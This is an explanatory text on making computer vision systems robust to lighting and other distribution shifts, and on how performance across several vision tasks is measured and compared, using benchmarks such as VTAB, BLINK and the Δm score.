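Engineers can make a vision system more robust by modelling light, varying the training images, preserving what the network learned in earlier training, adapting the network to new conditions, or changing the images it receives. Most of these methods require some knowledge of the conditions the system will face. If a factory plans to replace its white lamps with yellow ones, for example, engineers can photograph the parts under yellow light and train the network on those images. They cannot collect such images for conditions they have not anticipated.

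### Modelling the light

Before large training collections existed, researchers tried to calculate how an object would look under new light. This is fairly easy with a fixed viewpoint, because the readings each lamp produces at a pixel add together. Suppose lamp A alone gives two pixels readings of 80 and 20, and lamp B alone gives them 10 and 60. With both lamps on, the readings are 90 and 80. With A at half strength and B at double strength, they are 60 and 130. This works for the sensor's raw readings but not for gamma-encoded pixel values.

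An image with n pixels is a list of n numbers, so it is also a point in a space with n dimensions. Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object*, proved that all images of an object from one viewpoint, under every possible lighting, form a convex cone in this space. Brightening the light multiplies every pixel by the same factor, and adding two images from the cone always gives another image in the cone. For a convex matte object and one distant lamp, the image is:

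x = max(Bs, 0)

Each row of B contains the direction and reflectance of the surface at one pixel, and s contains the lamp's direction and strength. The maximum sets a pixel to zero where the surface faces away from the lamp. With several lamps, the image is the sum of the images that each lamp would produce alone.

Three pictures of an object under different lights are often enough to work out its whole cone, even if the lamp positions are unknown. An object such as a ball, whose surface faces every direction, may need five. However, the exact cone for an object with 1,000 distinct surface directions has 1,000 dimensions and up to 999,002 different shadow patterns.

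Basri and Jacobs (2001), in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces*, proved that nine dimensions are enough to accurately approximate images of convex matte objects under distant light. Each point on a matte surface collects light from a whole hemisphere, which blurs away fine detail in the lighting. The nine dimensions correspond to the coarse patterns that remain: one for uniform light, three for light that is stronger on one side, and five for the next level of detail. According to *Nine Points of Light*, objects that cast shadows on themselves need slightly more dimensions.

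*In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) compared several methods on 450 pictures of ten faces, each lit from 45 directions. The table gives error rates for two ranges of angle between the lamp and the camera's axis.

| Method | 25 to 50 degrees | 50 to 77 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between pixel values | 11.7% | 65.0% |
| Linear model without shadows | 1.7% | 12.9% |
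| Cone with surfaces that face away from the lamp | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| Cone that also includes cast shadows | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Modelling the light worked extremely well here, but the test used ten people, all included in the system in advance and viewed from one angle. In *From Few to Many*, Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman extended the method to faces seen from different viewpoints. It still needs a separate model for each person, which is practical for a list of known faces but not for a detector that must recognise unfamiliar chairs.

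### Why no measurement ignores the light completely

A simpler solution would be a measurement that differs between objects but stays the same when only the light changes. Chen and colleagues proved that no such measurement can be computed from a single image, even for matte objects lit by one distant lamp. They did this by showing how to construct, for any two images, an object that could have produced both under different lighting.

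Suppose image J comes from a lamp beside the camera and image I from a lamp to one side, both of the same strength. At each pixel, J is proportional to ρ × n₁ and I to ρ × n₂. Here ρ is the reflectance, n₁ measures how directly the surface faces the camera, and n₂ measures how directly it faces the side lamp. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown reflectance:

I / J = n₂ / n₁

This ratio is the slope of the surface along the row of pixels. If a pixel's brightness is 60 in I and 120 in J, the slope is 0.5, so the surface height changes by half a pixel's width from that pixel to the next. Adding up the slopes along each row gives a shape, and the brightness in J then determines how pale each point must be. The full proof covers nearly every pair of lamp directions and shows that the shape need not cast shadows on itself.

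For any two images, such as one of a cat and one of a teapot, some painted relief would look like the cat under one lamp and like the teapot under another. A measurement that ignores lighting would have to give both images the same value, because they could show the same relief. Since this is true of every pair, the measurement would give all images the same value and could not tell any objects apart.

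Although the theorem rules out certainty, a system can still make good guesses, because reliefs like this hardly ever occur. Some measurements also change much less than others when the lighting changes. On a flat poster, moving the lamp alters how strongly brightness changes across a printed edge, but not the direction in which it changes. On a curved surface of one colour, brightness usually changes most in the direction of the strongest curvature. Chen and colleagues checked this with 1,280 pictures of 20 objects under 64 flashes. In the face test, comparing only these directions gave an error rate of 1.4% under the most extreme lighting, with one training picture per person.

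A vision system can also get around the theorem by using several images of the same object or by considering only certain kinds of object, such as flat ones. Neural networks can learn which shapes and materials are common, and so select a likely interpretation over a bizarre one.

### Teaching a network about light

Zhu and colleagues trained a network to keep lighting information instead of discarding it. They rendered views from 102,197 camera positions along a path through simulated homes, each under ten kinds of lighting. The network, a ResNet-50, learned to match views from nearby positions regardless of lighting, and to match views with the same lighting regardless of what they showed. The researchers reserved one eighth of its final output for lighting. After this training, they froze the network and trained small heads for other tasks.

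| Test | Ordinary training | Lighting-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Objects in the low-light collection ExDark | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Type of lighting in ExDark | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| Detection on PASCAL VOC (average precision) | 48.6 | 48.9 |

The method made the network better at identifying the lighting but did not clearly help it recognise objects in dark photographs, where the gain was no larger than the variation between the three training runs. The gain on ImageNet was larger than that variation. The networks are also weak by current standards, since large encoders such as DINOv3 reach about 88% on ImageNet with frozen features. A stronger network might benefit less, because its training images would already cover far more kinds of lighting.

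The gains depended on realistic lighting. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rendered lighting with simple changes to brightness, contrast, colour and gamma, the gains shrank to half a point or less, which is within the variation between runs. Adjusting brightness does not move shadows or highlights. Giving half of the output to lighting lowered ImageNet accuracy to 19.4%, below that of ordinary training.

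### Varying the training images

Most researchers train the network on more varied images rather than building physics into it. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes this method, called data augmentation, as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. For example, a network trained on rotated and recoloured copies of a dog photograph, all labelled "dog", learns not to depend on the photograph's angle or exact colours.

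Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced a widely used version. For each training photograph, it works as follows:

1. Apply a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. Do this three times to the original, with a new chain each time.
2. Blend the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
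3. Blend this mixture with the original photograph, again using a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to make a second altered copy.
5. Train the network to label the original correctly and to give similar predictions for all three versions.

For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 120 in the original and 100, 150 and 200 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is 135. If the original has a weight of 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 135 = 129. Blending matters because a long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, while a blend still contains much of the original.

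The last step adds a penalty for disagreement to the usual training error:

JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)]

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the three versions, M is their average, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero if the three predictions are identical.

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4. Its error on uncorrupted images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10's small images, the error was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with random chains alone, 13.1% with blended chains, and 11.2% with the full method.

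These scores are now mainly of historical interest because large encoders do far better on ImageNet-C. Adding more augmentation can also reduce robustness. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 11.2% to 13.3%.

### Why the gains stay close to the variations used

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left noise, blur and other operations that appear in ImageNet-C out of AugMix. But the remaining operations can still produce images that resemble those corruptions. For example, AugMix overlays shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks much like motion blur.

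Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how closely augmentations resemble corruptions. They represented each alteration by the average change it caused in a network's features, then measured the distance between a corruption and the most similar example from an augmentation method. Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions; brightness was one of the exceptions.

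A few training images similar to the ones a vision system will face can be enough to make it more robust. A network trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels) kept a low error on impulse noise until almost none of its training images contained it. This may be one reason why training on a web collection helps even when only a small share of its pictures are dark or blurred.

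Mintun and colleagues also built a new test from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They matched its difficulty to ImageNet-C's for an ordinarily trained network, so a method that improves robustness in general should score about the same on both. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 and the improvement over ordinary training.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
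|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random patches, did equally well on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix kept about 60% of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. AugMix uses a wider range of alterations, so one of them is more likely to resemble a new corruption. DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by disturbing the network that processes them, did best in combination with AugMix. But that combination, which cut the error by 31 points on one kind of noise, cut it by only about 2 on a corruption that adds dark star shapes.

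Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error on the new test. This supports Mintun and colleagues' explanation that networks trained with augmentation did worse because the new corruptions were unlike their augmentations, not because the test was harder.

Resemblance also matters with real cameras. AugMix and DeepAugment, which are strong digital alterations, did not help ResNet-50 on ImageNet-ES, with or without real captures. Baek and colleagues measured 53.7% accuracy when they combined these alterations with real captures, compared with 55.8% when they added real captures to simple cropping and flipping.

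Baek and colleagues also report a result that looks more favourable to augmentation. A published ResNet-50 that used AugMix and DeepAugment reached 53.3% under automatic exposure, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. However, they list a much larger training set for the augmented network, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from augmentation.

### Learning how conditions change images

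Simple operations cannot turn a sunny street into a snowy one, but a network can learn to do so from examples of both. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) calls such a network a model of natural variation. It takes a picture x and a setting δ, which controls details such as the amount of snow, and produces a changed picture G(x, δ). Training then looks for the settings that cause the most trouble:

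minimise over the weights: average of [ max over δ of loss(G(x, δ), y) ]

The inner step finds the version of the picture that gives the classifier the largest error, and the outer step changes the classifier's weights to reduce that error. The label y stays the same, because a stop sign in snow is still a stop sign. The classifier therefore trains on difficult snowy images as well as average ones.

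A model of snow can also work on pictures it was not trained on. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes experiments that reuse learned models on new datasets. This could save work for a company that has snowy pictures from one city and needs a classifier for another. But the approach requires an accurate model of how the images will vary, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. A model trained on light snow may produce poor images of blizzards and cannot produce images of dust.

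Current image generators can repaint scenes without separate training for each condition. Training on repainted scenes helped the driving planners described earlier, though less than using a frozen DINOv3 encoder did. Generated pictures also contain the generator's mistakes. If the generator draws fog without hiding distant cars, the planner learns that distant cars are visible in fog.

Ordinary training can greatly improve a model's performance when it includes real examples of the conditions the model will face, as Li and colleagues found with the distortions in LAION-C. They note that the trained model probably relies on "spurious" features that people would not use. Relying on these features may be harmless while the distortion stays the same, but the model could fail when the distortion changes.

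### Keeping what pretraining gave

Encoders trained on web images learn from a wide variety of images, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can undo some of the benefit. If a company fine-tunes an encoder on photographs of its products on a white table, training favors any change that helps with those photographs, even one that makes the features less useful in a dark warehouse.

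Freezing the encoder avoids the problem, as the tests of driving planners and simulated robots showed. However, a frozen encoder cannot learn details that its original training missed, such as the difference between two nearly identical machine parts.

WiSE-FT, a method that Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), is a compromise. It fine-tunes the whole network and then averages each weight with its original value:

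w = (1 − α) × w_original + α × w_fine-tuned

WiSE-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and α sets the share given to the fine-tuned weights. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.60 and α is 0.5, the final value is 0.50. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the original. WiSE-FT improved accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points.

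Averaging the weights of a network before and after fine-tuning works because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and often changes them only slightly, so corresponding weights still have similar functions. Averaging two separately trained networks usually fails, because a weight that helps to detect wheels in one might help to detect fur in the other.

Neither freezing nor averaging requires examples of the conditions the system will face, so both are useful when those conditions are uncertain. But they can only preserve robustness that the encoder already has. If its training images included few thermal pictures or microscope slides, it may have little robustness to preserve on such images. The best value of α can differ between shifts. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable default, but finding the best one requires labelled images from the new conditions.

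### Adapting before use

When a developer has pictures from the new setting but no labels for them, domain adaptation can combine these pictures with labelled ones from the old setting. For example, a carmaker can record thousands of hours of driving at night quite cheaply, but labelling every pixel of a single street scene can take more than an hour.

Some methods make the features of both sets so similar that a second network can no longer tell which set a picture came from. Others use self-training, in which the network labels the new pictures itself and trains on its most confident answers. *MIC*, published by Hoyer, Dai and colleagues in 2022, extends self-training by hiding patches of a new picture and training the network to match what a slowly updated copy of itself predicts from the whole picture. The network therefore has to use the surroundings, for example to work out that a hidden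 patch between two pieces of pavement is probably pavement too.

The researchers trained a segmentation network on labelled scenes from a video game and unlabelled photographs of real streets. It reached a mean IoU of 75.9% on real streets, although none of its training labels came from them. This is strong evidence that unlabelled pictures can make up for a large difference in appearance.

Self-training can also reinforce mistakes. If the network confidently labels wet road as water, it will train on that error. Matching the features of two sets can go wrong when their contents differ. If the daytime pictures contain many pedestrians and the night pictures almost none, the matching may pair some pedestrians with lamp posts. Domain adaptation also prepares a system for the setting in the new pictures, so adapting a car to night in Munich gives it no training for dust storms in Arizona.

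### Adapting while in use

Test-time adaptation changes the network as new pictures arrive, so developers do not need to predict the conditions. The simplest form updates the statistics that many networks use to normalise their features. Suppose a feature averages 10 on clear pictures, with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 on foggy pictures, with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 7 is above average for fog, but normalising it with the clear-picture statistics gives (7 − 10) / 2 = −1.5, which looks unusually low. Normalising it with the fog statistics gives (7 − 6) / 1 = +1. Mintun and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues in which this kind of update reduced errors on corrupted images.

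TENT, a method by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), also makes the network more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the classes, and p is the predicted probability of each. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% cat and 10% dog has an entropy of 0.33. After each batch of pictures, TENT adjusts only the scale and offset of the normalised features to lower the average entropy. On ImageNet-C, it reduced ResNet-50's error from about 60% to 44% without using any labels.

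The method works because confident predictions are more often right than uncertain ones. But low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer. A network that calls every picture a cat with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. Niu, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), found that methods of this kind can become unstable or fail in three common situations:

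- The batch is very small, perhaps a single picture, so its statistics are unreliable.
- The batch mixes several conditions, such as fog and noise, which need different corrections.
- The classes arrive unevenly, as when a car spends an hour on a motorway and sees almost nothing but other vehicles.

A camera in use normally supplies images in small batches, in the order they were taken, with different corruptions mixed together, whereas benchmark tests often supply large, shuffled batches with one corruption at a time. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well methods like TENT work outside the laboratory.

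A network's confidence is also a less reliable guide to its accuracy after a shift. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that networks are already overconfident on familiar images and become much more so on unfamiliar ones. Augmentation can reduce this problem. AugMix lowered the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 23.0 to 8.5 points, averaged over four networks.

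A safer system might ignore uncertain images when adapting, limit how far its weights can move, and periodically return to its original weights. These precautions also limit how much it can adapt. Even with them, adaptation poses a problem for safety testing, because a network that keeps changing is no longer exactly the one that engineers approved.

### Changing the input

The methods above all work with the image the camera has already taken. If that image is badly exposed, it may be easier to take a better one. ImageNet-ES showed how much accuracy a good camera setting can recover, but its best settings were chosen using the correct labels.

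*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* describes Lens, which chooses camera settings without knowing the correct answers. It photographs a scene with several candidate settings, scores each picture for the network in use, and keeps the best. The choice depends on the network as well as the scene, because different networks may work best with different settings. Taking the pictures causes most of the delay, especially when shutter times are long. This delay may be acceptable for a camera inspecting a stationary part but not for one on a moving car.

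A system can avoid taking extra pictures by predicting the right camera settings. *JOCA* (2025) uses each video frame to choose the exposure time and gain (amplification) for the next one. Its control network combines features of the whole image, features related to the task, and the settings of the previous frame. The chosen settings may work poorly if the next frame is very different, for example when a car leaves a tunnel.

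*JOCA* also optimises the camera hardware for the task, including the size of the sensor's pixels. A pixel collects light in proportion to its area, so one that is 1.5 times as wide collects 2.25 times as much. However, fewer of these larger pixels fit on a sensor of the same size, so small or distant objects lose detail. The best pixel size for detecting pedestrians may differ from the best size for attractive photographs. The method simulates motion blur and noise during this search, so a design that works well in simulation still needs to be tested in a real camera.

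Another option is to skip some of the camera's processing and give the network raw sensor data. Suppose two surfaces reflect 22% and 20% of the light, and the image is underexposed by six stops. A sensor with 16,384 levels records them as about 56 and 51. In a finished file with 256 gamma-encoded levels, both become 19, and brightening the image later cannot separate them. Noise may hide the difference in a single raw pixel, but averaging over many pixels can recover it.

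Raw data has disadvantages too. Nearly all large training datasets contain processed photographs, so raw data is out of distribution for an encoder trained on them. Raw values also differ between sensors, so changing cameras can introduce another distribution shift. Developers can instead keep the processing and tune it for the network, but this requires access to software that camera makers often keep private.

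Better input cannot solve every problem. A longer exposure helps in a dark room, but no camera setting makes an upside-down chair look familiar.

### What each approach has to know in advance

| Approach | Knowledge needed before use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the light | Pictures of each object to be recognised | Impractical for broad classes such as chairs |
| Augmentation | Alterations that resemble the coming changes | Gains shrink on dissimilar changes |
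| Learned or generated variation | Examples or a description of the condition | Errors in the generated pictures |
| Frozen features or WiSE-FT | None about the specific condition | Depends on what pretraining covered |
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled pictures from the new setting | Tied to that setting |
| Test-time adaptation | None | Can make the network worse |
| Camera control | None about the scene | Fixes only what the camera can change |

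If developers know the conditions a system will face, training on real examples of them is usually the best choice. A camera above a conveyor belt may face only three kinds of lamp and some dust, and a few days of recording could cover them all. For a delivery robot that will visit thousands of homes, a broadly trained encoder with frozen or averaged weights is a better starting point, because no list of alterations will cover every home. Camera control can help in both cases because it adjusts exposure before the image reaches the network.

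Developers cannot train a system for conditions they have not imagined, but testers can estimate how it would cope with them. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting corruptions as one would any other data, with some for training, others for choosing between methods, and a third group, unlike the first two, for the final test. If a developer tries twenty methods on ImageNet-C and keeps the best one, ImageNet-C is no longer an independent test of that method.

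A system can also try to detect pictures that are too unusual to trust, then slow down or ask a person for help. Baek and colleagues tested five detection methods on ImageNet-ES. ViM, a recent method that is very good at spotting unknown kinds of object, accepted many badly exposed pictures that the classifier then got wrong. An older, simpler method, which uses only the classifier's highest predicted probability, followed the classifier's accuracy more closely. A warning system that works for unfamiliar objects may therefore fail to flag pictures of familiar objects in bad light.

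## How is performance on several vision tasks measured at once?

A household robot may need one model that recognises objects, outlines them and judges their distance. Each task has its own metric, and combining the raw scores directly gives arbitrary results. Suppose model A has a mean IoU of 60% in segmentation and an average depth error of 0.30 metres, while model B has 55% and 0.20 metres. Lower errors are better, so a tester might subtract the error from the IoU, which gives 59.7 for A and 54.8 for B. With the error in centimetres, A gets 30 and B gets 35, so the choice of unit determines which model ranks higher.

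Scores on different tasks can be hard to compare even when both are percentages. A model can get 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions by guessing, but it has to segment images fairly well to get a mean IoU of 50%. Researchers therefore either choose tasks that share a metric or convert each score to a common scale before averaging.

### Nineteen tasks with the same budget

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, chose tasks that share a metric. Their benchmark, VTAB, measures how well a pretrained network adapts to new tasks with little data. The network gets 1,000 labelled images for each of 19 tasks, and its earlier training must not include any of the test tasks' images. The tasks form three groups:

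- Seven natural tasks use ordinary photographs, for example of pets, flowers or house numbers.
- Four specialised tasks use aerial, satellite or medical images.
- Eight structured tasks concern the layout of a scene, such as how many objects it contains or how far away the nearest vehicle is. Most of these images are computer graphics.

Zhai and colleagues turned every task into classification so that all of them could be scored by accuracy. For example, instead of estimating the distance to a vehicle, a model chooses which range the distance falls in. The scores can then be averaged across tasks, but this approach leaves out tasks that need an answer for every pixel, such as full segmentation. It also counts a small error in distance the same as a large one.

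In the main study, each method was tested with only four combinations of training settings per task, which limited the advantage of extensive tuning. A network without pretraining averaged 42.1%, one pretrained to recognise how photographs were rotated averaged 59.6%, and one pretrained with ImageNet's labels averaged 65.6%. Pretraining with labels helped most on natural photographs, but networks pretrained without labels did slightly better on the structured tasks.

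An average also depends on how many tasks of each kind it contains. Consider two hypothetical models:

| | Natural (7 tasks) | Specialised (4) | Structured (8) | Average of tasks | Average of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 81% | 80% | 50% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| Model B | 70% | 80% | 60% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

B wins if every task counts equally, and A wins if every group does. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the same problem with real results. It tested 32 models on all of VTAB, and the winner depended on which groups were counted.

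Sampling error is a smaller concern. According to *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), VTAB's test sets range from 711 to 73,728 images. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points on the smallest set and 0.15 on the largest. The standard error of the 19-task average would be at most about a third of a point.

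### Many outputs for one image, many datasets for one model

VTAB uses different images for most of its tasks, but some other collections have several kinds of label for the same image. NYUv2, for example, has 1,449 labelled indoor photographs from a depth camera, and researchers use them to test segmentation, depth and surface normals together. This lets a tester check whether a model that misses a chair also misjudges the distance to it.

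Taskonomy, which Zamir and colleagues introduced in 2018, covers 26 tasks on about four million images from some 600 buildings. They used it mainly to find out which tasks help each other, by training a network for one task and reusing its features for another. Many of the labels come from 3D scans, but the object classes come from other networks, so a high score on object classes partly reflects agreement with those networks.

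*Single-Input Multi-Output Model Merging* (2025) uses mean IoU for segmentation, error in degrees for surface normals and absolute error for depth on NYUv2. On Taskonomy it uses absolute error for every task, but these errors are not on a common scale, because an error of 0.1 in a depth map has no fixed relation to an error of 0.1 in a map of edges.

The Robust Vision Challenge, first held in 2018, tests each model on several datasets for the same task. A segmentation model, for instance, has to process street scenes, indoor scenes and everyday photographs with the same weights. This discourages developers from tuning a model to one camera or city. However, entrants may train on the datasets' own training images, so the challenge tests how well a model handles varied conditions more than how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

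The organisers rank the entries on each dataset and then combine the rankings. Ranks have no units, but they don't show the size of a lead. A model that is one point better than another on two datasets and 20 points worse on a third would rank higher on two of the three.

### Questions that separate visual skills

Many VLMs cannot produce a depth map or an outline, so researchers test them with questions. General question sets are a poor test of vision, because VLMs can answer many of the questions without the picture. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 did well on such sets when given a written description instead of the picture.

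BLINK consists of 3,807 multiple-choice questions from 14 tasks that are hard to solve from a description of the image. Several tasks concern the effects of light and viewpoint. In one, the model must match a point across two photographs taken in different light or from different positions. In another, it must decide which of two marked points has the darker surface, which requires separating reflectance from shading.

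People averaged 95.7%, while GPT-4V, the best model at the time, averaged 51.3%. Random guessing would score about 38%, so GPT-4V closed only 23% of the gap between guessing and human performance. Specialist models beat GPT-4V by 62.8 percentage points at matching points between photographs and by 38.7 at judging relative depth.

Scores labelled "BLINK" are not always comparable. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) uses only six of BLINK's tasks and leaves out the IQ puzzles because they do not directly test perception. It also replaces the depth questions, which compare two points, with harder ones that compare three to five. Guessing is right half the time with two points and a fifth of the time with five.

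Newer tests measure narrower visual skills. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions on 22 skills that children develop early, such as following a line through a tangle. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. Each skill has only about 18 questions, so the score for a single skill has a standard error of up to 12 points, and only large differences between skills are meaningful.

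In *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), Su, Lin and colleagues published a larger test, with 2,876 questions on 21 skills. They kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, then removed questions that were already easy for models. The table gives results in per cent for the two best of eight models.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding, including counting | 31.7 | 31.1 |
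| Recognising things, actions and colours | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| Fine differences | 83.4 | 61.9 |
| Following lines and contours | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Spatial understanding | 65.1 | 64.5 |
| Reading text | 58.0 | 62.7 |
| Shapes and charts | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| *All questions* | 65.6 | 63.9 |
| *Average of the seven categories* | 64.9 | 60.1 |

The overall scores differ by 1.7 points, but the category averages differ by 4.8. Questions on reading text, shapes and charts make up 71% of the total, so the overall score mostly reflects those. A buyer who wants a model to read labels might still prefer Qwen. The comparison is not perfectly even because Qwen received resized images and GPT-6 Astra received the originals.

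Two tests of nominally the same skill can also give very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4% on counting in PerceptionBench, another 2026 test, according to the leaderboard figures in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), but 10.7% in HumanSightBench. One counting question in HumanSightBench involves finding 106 rings of exactly the same colour, and removing easy questions lowers every model's score. These scores rank models on difficult pictures and do not estimate how often a model miscounts in everyday use.

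### The multi-task score Δm

When the metrics differ, researchers commonly compare each result with that of a network trained for that task alone. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey, defines the multi-task score as the average relative change:

Δm = (1/T) Σ (−1)^l × (M − B) / B

T is the number of tasks, M is the model's result on a task and B is the single-task baseline. The exponent l is 1 if lower values are better and 0 otherwise, so a rise in error counts as a loss. The units cancel because each difference is divided by a result in the same units, so metres and centimetres give the same answer.

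The calculation below for GPT-4o uses figures from *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025). Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues obtained the model's answers through chains of simple questions about parts of each image, and tested the specialists the same way. Grouping means marking all the pixels that belong to the same object as a given point.

| Task | GPT-4o | Specialist | Relative change, sign corrected |
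|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (mean IoU) | 44.89 | 60.64 | −26.0% |
| Detection (AP) | 31.87 | 51.54 | −38.2% |
| Grouping (mean IoU) | 59.06 | 72.35 | −18.4% |
| Depth (AbsRel, lower is better) | 0.618 | 0.528 | −17.0% |
| **Δm** | | | **−24.9%** |

GPT-4o is therefore about 25% worse than the specialists on average. Δm is normally used more narrowly, to measure what a network loses by sharing its weights between tasks. This requires a baseline with the same kind of encoder and equally careful tuning. GPT-4o and the specialists differ in design, size and training data, so its Δm measures the gap between these particular systems.

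An average can also hide a large loss on one task. *Multi-Task Learning with Multi-Query Transformer for Dense Prediction* (2022) reports a Δm of −6.8% for a small network trained on five tasks together. The network's segmentation score fell 17%, from 62.2 to 51.5, while its score for finding the most prominent object fell only 2%.

Δm also depends on the metric chosen for each task. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a relative gain of 5.6%, but the same improvement measured as error rate, from 10% to 5%, is a relative gain of 50%. A team can raise its Δm without changing the model by reporting error for its best task and accuracy for the others.

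### Rescaling between a guess and a specialist

In the GPT-4o calculation, depth shows the smallest loss of the four tasks. But Δm takes no account of how well a model could do without seeing the image. Rescaling does, by setting a blind guess to 0% and the specialist to 100%:

rescaled score = (model − blind guess) / (specialist − blind guess)

Ramachandran and colleagues obtained blind guesses by giving the model a blank image. The blind guess has a mean IoU of 0.03 in segmentation and an error of 0.758 in depth, so GPT-4o's rescaled scores are:

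- Segmentation: (44.89 − 0.03) / (60.64 − 0.03) = 74%
- Depth: (0.618 − 0.758) / (0.528 − 0.758) = 61%

The formula needs no sign correction, because both differences are negative when lower is better. Segmentation is now the stronger task.

The order reverses because a blind guess scores almost zero in segmentation but does fairly well in depth. GPT-4o's depth error is 0.090 higher than the specialist's. Δm divides this difference by the specialist's error of 0.528, which gives a loss of 17%. The other method divides it by the specialist's improvement over a blind guess, which is only 0.230, and gives a loss of 39%. In segmentation, the blind guess scores so close to zero that both methods give a loss of 26%.

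Blind guesses about depth do well for two reasons. The models tend to place whatever is higher in the picture further away, which is often right in a room because the floor nearest the camera appears at the bottom. The test also stretches and shifts each predicted depth map to fit the true distances as closely as possible, so even a guess gets the overall scale of the room roughly right.

Rescaled scores depend on their end points too, as the same GPT-4o results show:

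| Value set to 100% | Segmentation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist held to the same procedure | 74% | 61% |
| Perfect answers at every step of the procedure | 54% | 61% |
| Specialist working without restrictions | 68% | 37% |

Depth is again the stronger task when perfect answers set the upper end of the scale. Perfect answers would raise segmentation to 83.41, well above the specialist's result, but would leave the depth error at 0.528 because the procedure's coarse regions limit its precision. Changing the metric from AbsRel to delta-1 also lowers GPT-4o's depth score in the first row from 61% to 45%. A claim that a model is better at one task than another should therefore include the metric and both end points.

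### Succeeding at everything at once

An average across tasks does not show how often a model gets every part of a job right. Suppose a robot has to find a cup, outline it and judge its distance, and it succeeds at each subtask in 90% of images. If the failures are independent, it succeeds at all three in about 73% of images (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the failures always occur in the same images, it succeeds at all three in 90%. If they never occur in the same image, each subtask fails in a different 10% of images, and the robot succeeds at all three in 70%.

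Failures on different subtasks often coincide because they share a cause, such as darkness. Suppose one image in ten is dark, and each of the robot's three subtasks succeeds in 98% of well-lit images but only 18% of dark ones. Each subtask then succeeds in 90% of all images. If the failures are otherwise independent, the robot completes the whole job in 85% of all images, compared with 73% if they were fully independent. But its success rate is 94% in well-lit images and less than 1% in dark ones.

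To measure joint success, a tester has to score all the subtasks on the same images. This is possible with NYUv2 and Taskonomy, but not with VTAB's separate accuracies, since most of them come from different images.

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests image descriptions by requiring several facts to be right at once. Each of the 1,038 images has, on average, 3.9 essential facts and 6.4 details that models often get wrong. If a description gets any essential fact wrong, it scores zero for that image. Otherwise, its score is the share of details it gets right, so five out of six details would score 83%.

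Under this rule, a model that gets each essential fact right 90% of the time would describe only about two thirds of images without an essential error, if its errors were independent. The best of 25 models, Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o scored 12.6%. Models often passed individual checks but not all of them. However, Wei and colleagues discarded images for which three leading models could not agree on a reference description, which may have removed some of the hardest images.

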